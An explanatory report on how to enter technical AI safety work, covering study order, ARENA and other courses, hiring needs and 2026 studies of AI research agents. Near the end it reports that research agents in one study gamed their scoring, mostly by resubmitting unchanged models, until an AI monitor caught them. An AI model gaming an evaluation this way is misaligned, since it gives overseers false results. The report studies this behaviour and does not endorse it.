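# Learning deep learning and coding first when entering technical AI safety

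## What the advice says, who gives it and why

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to stop AI systems from behaving in harmful or unintended ways. Most of these systems use deep learning, which is machine learning (ML) with neural networks of many layers. A training process adjusts a network's millions or billions of internal numbers until the output is good enough, without anyone writing down the rules the network follows.

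Many career guides advise technically inclined students who want to enter AI safety to start with practical skills: Python programming, some mathematics, and building and training neural networks. They leave conceptual alignment material for later. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, and the conceptual material is writing, mostly without experiments, about how advanced AI could go wrong and what a solution would need.

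The advice comes in two forms. The stricter form puts ML and coding before most of the alignment reading. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), Charlie Rogers-Smith recommended starting with two introductory texts on alignment, then learning Python, basic maths and deep learning, and leaving the longer reading programme until later. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses much the same order in its career review *AI safety technical research*: programming, maths, ML, and then safety.

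In the looser form of the advice, the two run alongside each other. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a guide by a practitioner, starts with working out which problems the reader cares about and surveying the research agendas, on the grounds that the skills worth learning depend on the problem. It then recommends learning Python, followed by PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks) and the public curriculum of ARENA, a London bootcamp for research engineers. The guide estimates that learning and job hunting together take about a year.

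The two forms of the advice differ less than they seem to. Rogers-Smith wrote for people who already knew the arguments for working on alignment, so his readers had done some conceptual reading before they started. None of these advisers tells students to skip the concepts, but they disagree about how much of the reading should wait until the student can train a network.

### Three jobs

Safety research ranges from empirical work, such as running experiments on existing models, to theoretical work, which involves using mathematics and argument to study present or future systems.

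Within empirical work, a research engineer (or contributor) builds and runs experiments, usually in a direction that other people set. A research lead chooses the questions and directs the project. Leads rely more on research taste, the ability to judge which questions and results are worth pursuing. A theoretical researcher proves theorems, builds formal frameworks or reasons about systems that do not exist yet. There are few theoretical posts. In May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of only one organisation, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, that hired people to contribute to theory without leading it.

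He also rated the skills each job needs, copying most of the ratings from a career FAQ by Rohin Shah. Shah now leads Google DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

| Skill | Research engineer | Research lead (empirical) | Research lead (theoretical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | strong | moderate | perhaps a little |
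| ML engineering | strong in most posts | moderate | not listed |
| Research taste | moderate | strong | extremely strong |
| Knowledge of alignment | moderate | strong | strong |

The advice fits research engineers best. Rogers-Smith thought some engineering jobs do not require studying alignment, though it helps. A research lead needs the same technical base, plus knowledge of the field, research taste and, in practice, usually a PhD.

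This advice fits theorists least well. 80,000 Hours advises that they can get by with less engineering than experimenters but need to know the safety field better. Rogers-Smith attributed the high bar for judgement and knowledge in theory to how little feedback reality provides. A failed experiment will often expose an engineer's wrong idea, but theorists may have to rely on critical colleagues and a good grasp of the existing arguments to catch theirs.

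The guides' general statements are sometimes narrower than they sound. Rogers-Smith's line that "everyone should learn" basic deep learning comes from a passage about empirical work. He also argued that students entering empirical work can begin before deciding between engineering and leading research, because the early steps are similar.

### How the advice took shape

An early version of this advice is Catherine Olsson's guide for 80,000 Hours, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). Olsson, an engineer at the AI research group Google Brain, wrote it for people who could already program well. She mainly recommended spending at least 200 hours implementing and debugging ML algorithms. She saw no need to focus on safety during that time and thought well-established algorithms were probably better for learning.

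Her example was Daniel Ziegler, who in January 2018 had strong software skills but only basic knowledge of ML. On advice from Dario Amodei, then head of OpenAI's safety team, Ziegler spent about six weeks full-time on deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward. He and a housemate read 20 to 30 papers and reimplemented a handful of the main algorithms. He then interviewed for the team and was hired. He later wished he had spent a little more time on fundamentals, by which he meant the concepts and mathematics of ML, not of alignment. This is a single case, and Ziegler was already a strong engineer, so it is weak evidence of how a beginner would fare.

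Two years later OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well across a wide range of tasks. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote that safety researchers had until then mostly only been able to predict what might go wrong. Now they could run experiments on a real, if weak, system that might already show some of the problems they had predicted. Those experiments needed custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had built anything like that. Jones wrote that Anthropic was "bottlenecked on aligned engineering talent", where "aligned" refers to people who share the concern about AI risk. Several other safety organisations had told him the same.

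Later readers have sometimes read more into this post than it contains. Jones was writing for people who were already excellent engineers, as every engineer at Anthropic had been before joining. He had planned a companion post on how to reach that level and said the topic was much harder than he expected. Half of his informal test for candidates was on coding. To pass the other half, they had to give a nuanced, well-considered answer about their thoughts on AI and the future.

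In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018 (with a reference to Jones) and that entrants needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. The requirement was already low, since the only safety-related qualification on Olsson's list was an interest in working on the subject.

More guides followed that year, among them Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering* (2022), which divides the route into seven levels. Mukobi assumed that readers were already interested in safety and wrote only about how to gain the skills. The field was tiny. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical research* (2022) put it at 100 to 200 full-time researchers, and 80,000 Hours estimated about 300 for the same year. The "EAs" in the title are members of the effective altruism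 movement, from which the field recruited heavily.

### The argument

Put together, the reasoning in these guides has four steps:

1. Most safety research now consists of experiments on neural networks.
2. Nobody can run those experiments without writing code, so employers require it.
3. Practical work gives fast feedback. A program runs or crashes, and a result matches the published one or misses it, so the learner finds out quickly what they have misunderstood.
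4. A newcomer can pick up the concepts along the way, including on the job.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) gives the fullest defence of this advice. Ngo, who was then working on AI governance at OpenAI, wrote that nearly all of the best work in ML and in alignment involves working closely with neural networks. He thought even theoretically minded people should plan to work with models regularly and learn to code well enough to do so.

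Ngo aimed his claim about mathematics at people from physics and maths, who he said tend to assume that they must spend a long time on theoretical foundations before they touch deep learning. He thought deep learning was a much shallower field than they expect. In his view, first-year undergraduate maths is enough to start doing research in it, people can fill the gaps later, and coding skill is a much more important prerequisite. None of this applies to alignment theory, which he wrote in the same post requires exceptional mathematical ability, a deep understanding of ML theory and good philosophical intuitions.

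Ngo noted that mentors are scarce. He advised newcomers to look for the best mentor available, even outside alignment, and to choose research with fast feedback if they have none. He also recommended exercises such as replicating published papers, which teach people to implement algorithms, debug experiments and interpret results. A finished replication can lead to new work.

Many junior researchers want to do "conceptual research", but Ngo told them to assume that it is useless until it "cashes out in writing code or proving theorems", and that they will have to do that work themselves. He made an exception for threat modelling, the study of how AI might lead to catastrophe, but said most of that is not concrete enough either. He thought a senior researcher with years of hands-on intuition might be able to step back and think at a high level, but he expected this approach to lead junior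 researchers away from useful work.

But Ngo still wanted people to think about concepts. Most research directions fail, so a researcher should look hard for the core intuition that makes a direction promising. He called this a type of conceptual research too, meant to guide a person's own experiments or proofs.

Ngo's recommendation is more careful than the summaries of it. He thinks all alignment researchers should eventually know the ideas in the standard introductory alignment course. But he thinks empirical skills should be the bigger priority for most people who have already decided on a career in alignment research and are not yet ML researchers.

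Both conditions matter. A student who is still deciding whether AI risk is worth a career needs some of the conceptual reading, because training image classifiers won't settle that question. Someone with an ML doctorate already has the skills the practical months would teach, so the concepts are the obvious gap. Ngo was advising people between these two cases, who are probably most readers of career guides.

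### Is there still a shortage of engineers?

Some of this reasoning, including the value of fast feedback and Ngo's estimate of the maths, is about how people learn, and whether it is right doesn't depend on the year. Other parts describe the job market of 2021 to 2023: safety teams could not find enough engineers, they would hire people who knew little about safety, and the field was so small that almost any competent entrant was a noticeable addition.

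The last of these has changed most. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring evidence gathered in late April, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone. That is about seven or eight times 80,000 Hours' 2022 estimate for the whole technical field. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Employers now describe a different gap. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs one of the largest of these fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They had plenty of talented juniors to choose from but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they hired very selectively and preferred people who could work alone from the start. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that it is hard to find people who can own and lead work independently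 and who care deeply about AI risk. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of organisations across AI safety, including policy. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists the hardest profiles to find as chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know AI, and does not include engineers.

Employers still want engineers. Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed three years of safety and security vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board. Software engineering was among the main skills in 20.7% of all postings and in 39.2% of those at AI companies, where only information security was more common, at 48.7%. Research was a main skill in 43% of all postings. These figures measure what employers asked for but not how much competition there was, and a skill that appears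 in many postings can still have hundreds of good applicants for each job.

Shah told Robert Wiblin, in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in December 2025, that the team at Google DeepMind needed more software engineering relative to ML research than it had a year or two before. He said the team knew what it wanted to do but struggled to get it into the company's models, where one change can upset a hundred other requirements. But beginners rarely get this work. According to MATS Research, putting safety measures into production at such companies takes senior engineering skills that people usually acquire over years in industry, and the companies fill many of these posts from their own staff.

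So Jones's claim still roughly holds. Excellent, experienced engineers were scarce in 2021, and some teams still want more of them. A student fresh from a deep learning course did not fill that gap then and still does not. Anthropic's recruiting is consistent with this. In autumn 2026 Anthropic (2026) opened a paid residency for professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers, with no ML background required, because the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most in AI research. The company expects to help them learn ML after they arrive.

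For beginners, coding has become more a requirement than an advantage. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that researchers on the Google DeepMind team have to be fairly skilled engineers. They also select for people who take extreme risks from AI seriously, and they ask applicants whose work history does not show this to explain why they want to move into the field. The 2022 note that entrants need little knowledge of safety is a poor guide to applying to such a team. The case for learning the concepts on the job has also weakened, because it assumes that senior staff have time to teach, and most organisations lack senior staff.

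## What to study, in what order and for how long

Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering* lays out a full order of study in seven levels, each with an objective, concrete goals and a list of courses to choose from. Mukobi wrote it partly to plan his own career and partly to help other students at Stanford.

| Level | Subject | What the student has done by the end |
|---|---|---|
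| 1 | Safety fundamentals | Finished an introductory reading group, written a reflection on one topic, and decided how convincing the arguments are |
| 2 | Software engineering | Learned Python to the level of a first university course, plus the command line, unit tests and Git, which keeps a history of changes to code |
| 3 | ML | Trained and evaluated a simple neural network on a standard task |
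| 4 | Deep learning | Written the training machinery from scratch and finished one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each |
| 5 | Transformers | Built a language model such as GPT-2 and checked it against the original |
| 6 | Reimplementing papers | Rebuilt the main method of at least five papers and checked the main results |
| 7 | Original experiments | Written down five or more research questions, run experiments and published the results |

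The "training machinery" of level 4 works in a loop. The program measures how wrong the network's output is, works backwards through the layers to find how much each internal number contributed to the error (backpropagation), and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. PyTorch does backpropagation automatically, so people can train networks without understanding it, but Mukobi wants students to write it themselves once.

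Level 5 has the clearest test of whether the student's code is correct. The student writes the code for a transformer, the neural network design used in today's language models, and loads the weights, or internal numbers, that OpenAI has published for its 2019 transformer GPT-2. The student then compares the network's outputs with those of the original. Almost any mistake in the code makes the outputs differ.

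Mukobi's "very rough" estimate is at least 100 to 200 hours per level, or 700 to 1,400 hours in total, which is 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. He compiled the list from other guides and from conversations with people in the field. He had not yet worked as a safety research engineer or done everything on the list.

Level 6 has the best support. Researchers or engineers at seven organisations, including Anthropic and DeepMind, told Mukobi that implementing a recent paper efficiently is a sign of a strong candidate and good practice for the job. But the time needed for this level is uncertain. Mukobi originally allowed 10 to 20 hours per paper, and removed the figure after a reader pointed out that DeepMind allowed a few hundred hours in its own hiring test. At 200 hours each, five papers would take 1,000 hours, more than his lower estimate for the whole route. The time depends heavily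 on the paper. As Mukobi replied, analysing an existing model takes much less time than testing a new training method.

Parts of the list are out of date. Mukobi suggests experimenting with GPT-3, the image generator DALL·E 2 and Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Newer models have long since surpassed all three. He gives long short-term memory networks as an example of a modern design, but transformers have largely replaced them for language. He also leaves out language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do. GPT-2 is also old but still worth building, because it is small enough for a student's computer and shares its basic design with much larger models.

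### Where the safety reading goes

Although Mukobi puts safety first and 80,000 Hours puts it last, the difference is small in practice. Mukobi tells readers not to wait until they finish level 1 before moving on, since it "kind of happens all the time". Level 1 is mainly meant to help them decide whether to continue. The 80,000 Hours review opens with the case for working on AI risk, so its readers have read the basic argument before they reach the advice on Python.

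ARENA scheduled its ninth bootcamp for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with about 30 places. The syllabus runs in this order:

- An optional week on deep learning fundamentals, including PyTorch and backpropagation.
- Transformers and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a network. Participants build their own GPT-2.
- Reinforcement learning, including the methods that developers use to train language models on human ratings or on answers a program can check.
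- Evaluations. Participants write a multiple-choice test for current models, build agents and meet AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.
- A one-week research project, often a replication or an extension of a published paper.

None of these weeks is set aside for reading the arguments about AI risk. But ARENA looks for applicants who care about safety and have "a solid understanding" of how they might contribute to it, which is hard to get without reading. All three routes therefore assume some conceptual reading before the more advanced engineering.

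ARENA is also much faster than Mukobi's plan. Its five weeks of 40 hours total 200 hours, which Mukobi would allow for one or two levels. Participants arrive able to code well, work in pairs and get help from teaching assistants, so someone studying alone is unlikely to keep that pace.

The sources agree on which maths matters. Each layer of a network multiplies lists of numbers by grids of numbers (linear algebra), training follows slopes downhill (calculus), and a language model's output is a set of probabilities. They differ a little on the amount:

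- 80,000 Hours recommends a quantitative degree but ranks maths well below programming and practical ML.
- Mukobi thinks the first few sections of each maths course may be enough for many engineers, because software now computes the derivatives.
- ARENA wants "some knowledge" of all three subjects and sends participants about eight hours of preparation, which includes some linear algebra.

Mukobi listed only a video series for single-variable calculus. A reader objected that the videos would probably not be enough without exercises, and 80,000 Hours considers the exercises the most useful part of a maths course. A student who has passed first-year university courses in these subjects can probably go straight to the code.

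### What one exercise teaches

A common first project is to train a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of small images. In Calvin University's *MNIST with PyTorch*, students build a network that takes the 784 pixels of an image and gives a score to each of the ten digits. Before writing any code, they estimate how well it should do without training.

Its accuracy should be about one in ten. The loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces, takes a short calculation. For this kind of task it is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single image is

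$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct digit. A table of logarithms in Thomas's *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (2025) shows how quickly the penalty grows: the loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, 2.30 when it is 0.1 and 4.61 when it is 0.01. An untrained network has no reason to prefer any digit, so it should give each a probability of about 1/10:

$$L = -\ln\frac{1}{10} = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$$

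The same calculation works for language models. GPT-2 predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so its loss should start near $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.82$.

Molas (2023) quotes a general rule from Andrej Karpathy, a well-known teacher of deep learning, which is to check that the loss starts at the correct value. A very different number points to a bug, and its size is often a clue to the cause. For example, if the digit classifier's loss starts at 73.7, which is 32 times the correct value of 2.30, the code has probably added up the losses for a batch of 32 images instead of averaging them.

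A starting loss of 4.15 suggests a different problem, usually that the initial weights are too large. A network that gives 91% probability to one digit and 1% to each of the other nine will be nearly right on a tenth of the images and badly wrong on the rest, for an average loss of about 4.15. A starting loss far below 2.30 is also suspicious. If the images are evenly divided among the digits, guesses unrelated to the right answers cannot average less than 2.30, so the answers may have leaked into the input.

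The check misses some mistakes. PyTorch's standard loss function converts the network's scores into probabilities itself, but beginners often convert them beforehand too. The loss still starts near 2.30. But the best scores the function can now receive are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and the second conversion turns that 1 into a probability of only 23%. The loss therefore can't fall below 1.46, however long the network trains. A student who knows that the loss should be able to approach zero will look for the mistake.

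### Six weeks in 2018

Daniel Ziegler prepared for OpenAI with a compressed version of levels 4 and 6. He had studied computer science at MIT, where he helped prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data. Stanford then admitted him to an ML doctorate although he had almost no ML experience. He went on leave after two weeks. As he told Wiblin and Harris in *PhD or programming?* (2018), he had a lot of ML to catch up on and no research plan of his own that he thought would make much difference.

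After a couple of months of small projects and thinking about what to do, he began the six full-time weeks of study with his housemate. They worked from a list of about 50 key deep reinforcement learning papers compiled by Josh Achiam, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. According to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), they got through 20 to 30 of them, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. That makes about 40 to 60 hours in total.

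The coding took longer. They spent 2 to 10 days on each algorithm, working on several in parallel while experiments ran. Ziegler sometimes worked 12 hours a day.

They tried each algorithm on very easy tasks before moving to harder ones, such as the Atari game Breakout. When an algorithm only partly worked, they reread the code and tracked diagnostic numbers, rather than just adjusting settings until the score improved. One was entropy, which measures how varied the program's choices are. If entropy drops sharply early in training, the program has stopped exploring. They worked on one algorithm, PPO, until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's published version. To match published versions, they had to copy small details, such as how the code scaled its inputs.

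Ziegler received offers from OpenAI and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, and chose OpenAI. He had learned the statistics and linear algebra he lacked as he needed them.

At 40 hours a week, Ziegler's six weeks come to 240 hours, not far above the 200-hour minimum in Olsson's guide, though his long days probably pushed the total higher. Few students now can count on the same speed, because Ziegler was already a strong programmer and was preparing for one interview with a team of about six people whose subject he knew in advance. It is easier to copy how he divided his time, with at most about a quarter of it spent reading papers.

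### A budget of 300 hours

A student with ten hours a week for 30 weeks has 300 hours, less than half of Mukobi's lower estimate. The table shows one way to spend them for a student who has taken first-year calculus and linear algebra but has done little programming.

| Part | Hours | Mukobi's minimum | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reading | 30 | 100 | You have written a page on which arguments convince you and had comments on it |
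| Python and tools | 50 | 100 | A small program of yours, with tests, is on GitHub |
| Maths revision and basic ML | 40 | 100 | You have trained a digit classifier and can explain its starting loss |
| Deep learning | 50 | 100 | You have written backpropagation yourself and finished one project |
| Transformers | 60 | 100 | Your GPT-2 gives the same outputs as the original |
| One replication | 70 | 100 | Your code and a short write-up are public |
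| Original experiments | 0 | 100 | – |

About 20 hours of the safety reading belong in the first two weeks, so that a student who finds the arguments unconvincing can stop before spending the other 280 hours. The remaining ten hours of reading can be spread over the later months.

This budget leaves out original experiments and four of Mukobi's five papers. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, probably the most serious loss, since developers rely on it to train language models. A student who can already program should spend the 50 Python hours on reinforcement learning instead. Students who have not studied calculus or linear algebra will probably run out of time before the replication, and would do better to take those subjects for credit at university.

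Seventy hours is enough only for a small replication, so the paper should analyse an existing model rather than train a large one. ARENA has public exercises on one suitable paper, which examines how GPT-2 identifies which of two people named in a sentence is receiving something. The exercises guide the student through the method, so they are good practice but weaker evidence of independent skill. 80,000 Hours advises anyone planning to spend more than 100 hours on replications to get feedback on their choice of papers first, perhaps from an organisation they hope to join.

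### Studying alone, and when to specialise

Mukobi warned that people who follow the guide by themselves have a high chance of failing for lack of support, whatever their ability. He recommended finding a mentor to answer questions and meeting other learners once or a few times a week. Learners can also set each other deadlines, such as promising to pay $20 if they have not read a paper and taken notes by Monday. 80,000 Hours also considers independent study tough for many people because it offers much less structure and mentorship. ARENA runs a Slack group for people working through its material on their own.

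Mukobi also warned against specialising too early or not at all. Students who specialise too early may get bored, or may find that the jobs they want need skills they never learned, so he suggested varying the projects in levels 3 to 5. Students who never specialise end up skimming many areas without learning any of them well enough to produce results. He thought the time to specialise was between levels 6 and 7.

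Ziegler did the opposite. Deep reinforcement learning was nearly his first serious ML project, and 80,000 Hours told readers that breadth "is not important" at that stage. The two pieces of advice suit different people. Ziegler could ignore everything else because he knew which team he wanted to join and what it worked on. A student with no particular employer in mind doesn't have that reason to specialise early.

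### When to stop and apply

Employers' hiring standards can help you judge when you have studied enough. In May 2022, DeepMind's safety teams said that, as a rough test, they would probably want to interview research engineers who could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours and shared the teams' interests. They looked for applicants who understood why alignment matters and could reason about systems that do not exist yet, but did not expect them to have read hundreds of alignment posts. They also did not expect engineers to have a PhD.

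The year before, Andy Jones of Anthropic had proposed a different test, which was whether you could add a feature to a major ML library, or fix a serious bug in it, with a few weeks' work. He chose this because it was close to what he and his colleagues did all day. It is harder for someone who has learned from short exercises, because it requires finding your way around a very large program that other people wrote. The student who has put in 300 hours will be closer to passing DeepMind's test than Jones's, and may not pass either.

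Recent adverts set a higher bar than a year of part-time study can reach:

- Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years of experience in software development, ML engineering or ML research, as well as experience of working with research teams.
- Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) describes a good fit as someone with significant engineering experience, some part in empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety work. It adds that candidates need not have every skill.
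- The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, with a deadline of 7 June 2026, wants engineers who can write production-quality Python and have worked with language models at scale. Applicants must also have a track record of relevant work and be able to supervise AI agents and check what they produce.

None of the three lists maths as a requirement. All of them call for experience of real projects, so the sensible next step for most beginners after 300 hours is an internship, a fellowship, a bootcamp or an ordinary engineering job. ARENA teaches deep learning in its optional first week, so a student who codes well and knows the basic maths can apply before finishing the transformer. 80,000 Hours recommends finding out what a particular role requires before studying ML for hundreds of hours.

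Students also have to prepare for coding tests both with and without AI help. Applicants to ARENA take a coding assessment, and *How to be an AI safety research engineer* warns that technical fellowships often expect people to write good code without a language model. It recommends practising on LeetCode, a website of short programming puzzles, only for applications that require it. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar and Shah use no LeetCode questions and allow AI coding agents in every engineering interview. They expect most candidates who choose to work without one to fail.

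## What courses achieve, and what coding is worth when AI writes code

ARENA ran its eighth bootcamp in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It received 571 applications and took 27 people, 26 of whom finished. They rated their own skills out of ten before and after the course, and estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone.

| Subject | Before | After | Estimated weeks alone |
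|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6, including PyTorch |
| PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 | – |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The estimates add up to 9.6 weeks for material that ARENA covers in four (the fifth week is for projects). The course saved the most time in reinforcement learning and the least in evaluations, where participants felt they could have learned much of the material on their own. A student who can take only one taught course should probably choose one that includes reinforcement learning, which the 300-hour budget leaves out.

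Participants rated themselves in surveys and took no final test, so the ratings measure confidence more than skill. A sizeable minority also said afterwards that they had rated themselves too low at the start, so part of the gain comes from correcting those ratings. The survey also had no comparison group, which matters because these participants would probably have learned a good deal in five weeks anywhere. Fewer than one applicant in 20 got in, twelve of the 26 participants held or were working towards doctorates, and eight already had experience in AI safety.

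Six participants finished the course with full-time safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had secured those jobs before it began. Another six were in hiring processes on the last day. Two of those processes came directly from being at ARENA or in the office it shares with other safety groups, and they were the only job prospects that ARENA could clearly trace to the course by then.

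TARA, a part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne, taught much of the same material to people who could not leave work or study for five weeks. They met every Saturday for 14 weeks from March to May 2025 and studied for about three and a half hours between sessions. In total, this took about 11 hours a week, close to the ten in the budget above. TARA took 21 of its 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Each had paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, refunded on completion.

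The organisers asked those 19 how likely they would have been to finish ARENA's curriculum alone. The average answer was 41.8%, and nine said 30% or less. These are guesses by people who had just completed a course they liked, and TARA skipped reinforcement learning, so the true figure could be well above or below that. But they fit with one ARENA participant's comment that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than the speed. The materials are free, but most people studying alone lack a fixed time each week and someone who expects them to turn up.

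### Teaching or research sprints

Some people who know these courses well think they teach the wrong thing. A research manager at MATS who had been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA wrote *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, which would replace the exercises with four one-week research projects. An optional first week would cover practical matters such as choosing GPUs and working with coding agents. Applicants would have to know ARENA's material already, which an automated quiz would check.

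The proposer complains that ARENA's exercises are small and come with a right answer and ready-made tests. The exercises give little practice in deciding what to run and judging whether the result means anything, both of which a researcher has to do.

The proposer also claimed that ARENA works mainly as a signal to other programmes. Many participants have already done safety research when they arrive. At least four people from ARBOx, a two-week Oxford course that condenses ARENA's curriculum, had gone on to elite fellowships. The proposer's hunch was that they would have had a very good chance of getting in anyway, because the courses and the fellowships select for much the same qualities.

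James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA's programme, replied that the ARBOx example could equally show that finishing a structured curriculum makes people better applicants. He said ARENA had looked at applicants near the cut-off and found that attending did affect what they went on to do. But that analysis is unpublished, and Hindmarch conceded that the effect could come from having ARENA on a CV. An ARBOx organiser added that participants rated the course 9.15 out of 10 on average for developing their technical skills, much higher than for its value as a signal, though these self-ratings have the same weaknesses as ARENA's.

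The two sides disagree less than the proposal's title suggests. The proposer agrees that attending ARENA is better than not attending. Hindmarch expects research sprints would teach more than ARENA does if everyone arrived knowing the material, but he doubts enough applicants would, since people generally struggle to work through it alone. TARA's 41.8% figure supports his doubt. The remaining question is whether four weeks of sprints are better than four weeks of exercises for the people who actually apply, which both sides call hard to measure. A course could learn a good deal by drawing lots among borderline applicants and following everyone for a year.

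Neel Nanda, who supervises interpretability researchers through MATS, gives a timetable that includes both. His guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) allows at most one month for the basics, for readers who already know Python and introductory ML. In that month they build GPT-2, using ARENA's tutorial or his own videos, and learn a few standard techniques well enough to code them. Then they move to research whether or not they feel ready:

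- For two to four weeks they do throwaway projects of one to five days each. If they have learned nothing in two hours, they try another approach.
- After that they work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint they drop the project unless it looks truly promising.

Nanda warns against the common habit of reading papers for months before writing any code. He also tells beginners to ignore research taste at first, because it can take months to learn whether an idea was good but only minutes to learn whether an experiment ran. Until they develop some taste, they can take a question from a mentor or slightly extend a published paper.

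His advice is for one field, which he considers unusually easy to learn alone, partly because it needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. The timetable would be harder to follow in work that needs large training runs. His advice suggests that the student with 300 hours could stop replicating the paper once the main result matches, and use what is left of the 70 replication hours to test a question of their own.

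### What AI can already do in research

One past participant in ARENA and MATS went further than the proposer. They wrote in the same discussion that coding agents now handle much of the detail that fills the exercises, and that the hard parts of research are asking the right question and designing an experiment to answer it. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to these claims.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a top conference.

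The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The human team patched one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite, but never had to help with the experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

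The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other was looking for a way to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example". AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

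Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But a second run of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in much the same way.

The result also depends on the standard, and workshops ask for less than the main conferences do. Raffel (2026) reported in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* that a coding agent given a few papers and a generic outline of the research process could produce a plausible workshop submission within hours. A first workshop paper will therefore be weaker evidence of a student's skill than it was a few years ago.

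Newer models have come out since. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard the group sets for its employees. This is only indirect evidence about safety research, but it suggests the gap has not closed.

Agents do much better when success is a number. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of agents to reduce ten known faults in small open models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score and tried again. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

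$$c = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

where $b$ is the model's result before training, $s$ is its result afterwards and 1 is perfect. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of $c$ over three to five tests. That mean multiplies the values together, so a method that did well on two tests and left a third unchanged scored zero.

The agents' methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a test they had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human one every time, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favored the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well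 as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

So even coming up with ideas can be automated once someone has turned the problem into a good set of tests. Chen and colleagues leave people to choose or build those tests. They also had to guard against cheating, which they found in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these methods resubmitted an unchanged model, which could score better by chance. An AI monitor caught them, but people had decided what it should look for.

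Choosing which work is worth doing is harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Over 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Another researcher would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both rank among the best on general tests of agents.

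This is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with confident ratings and a clear gap in score. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

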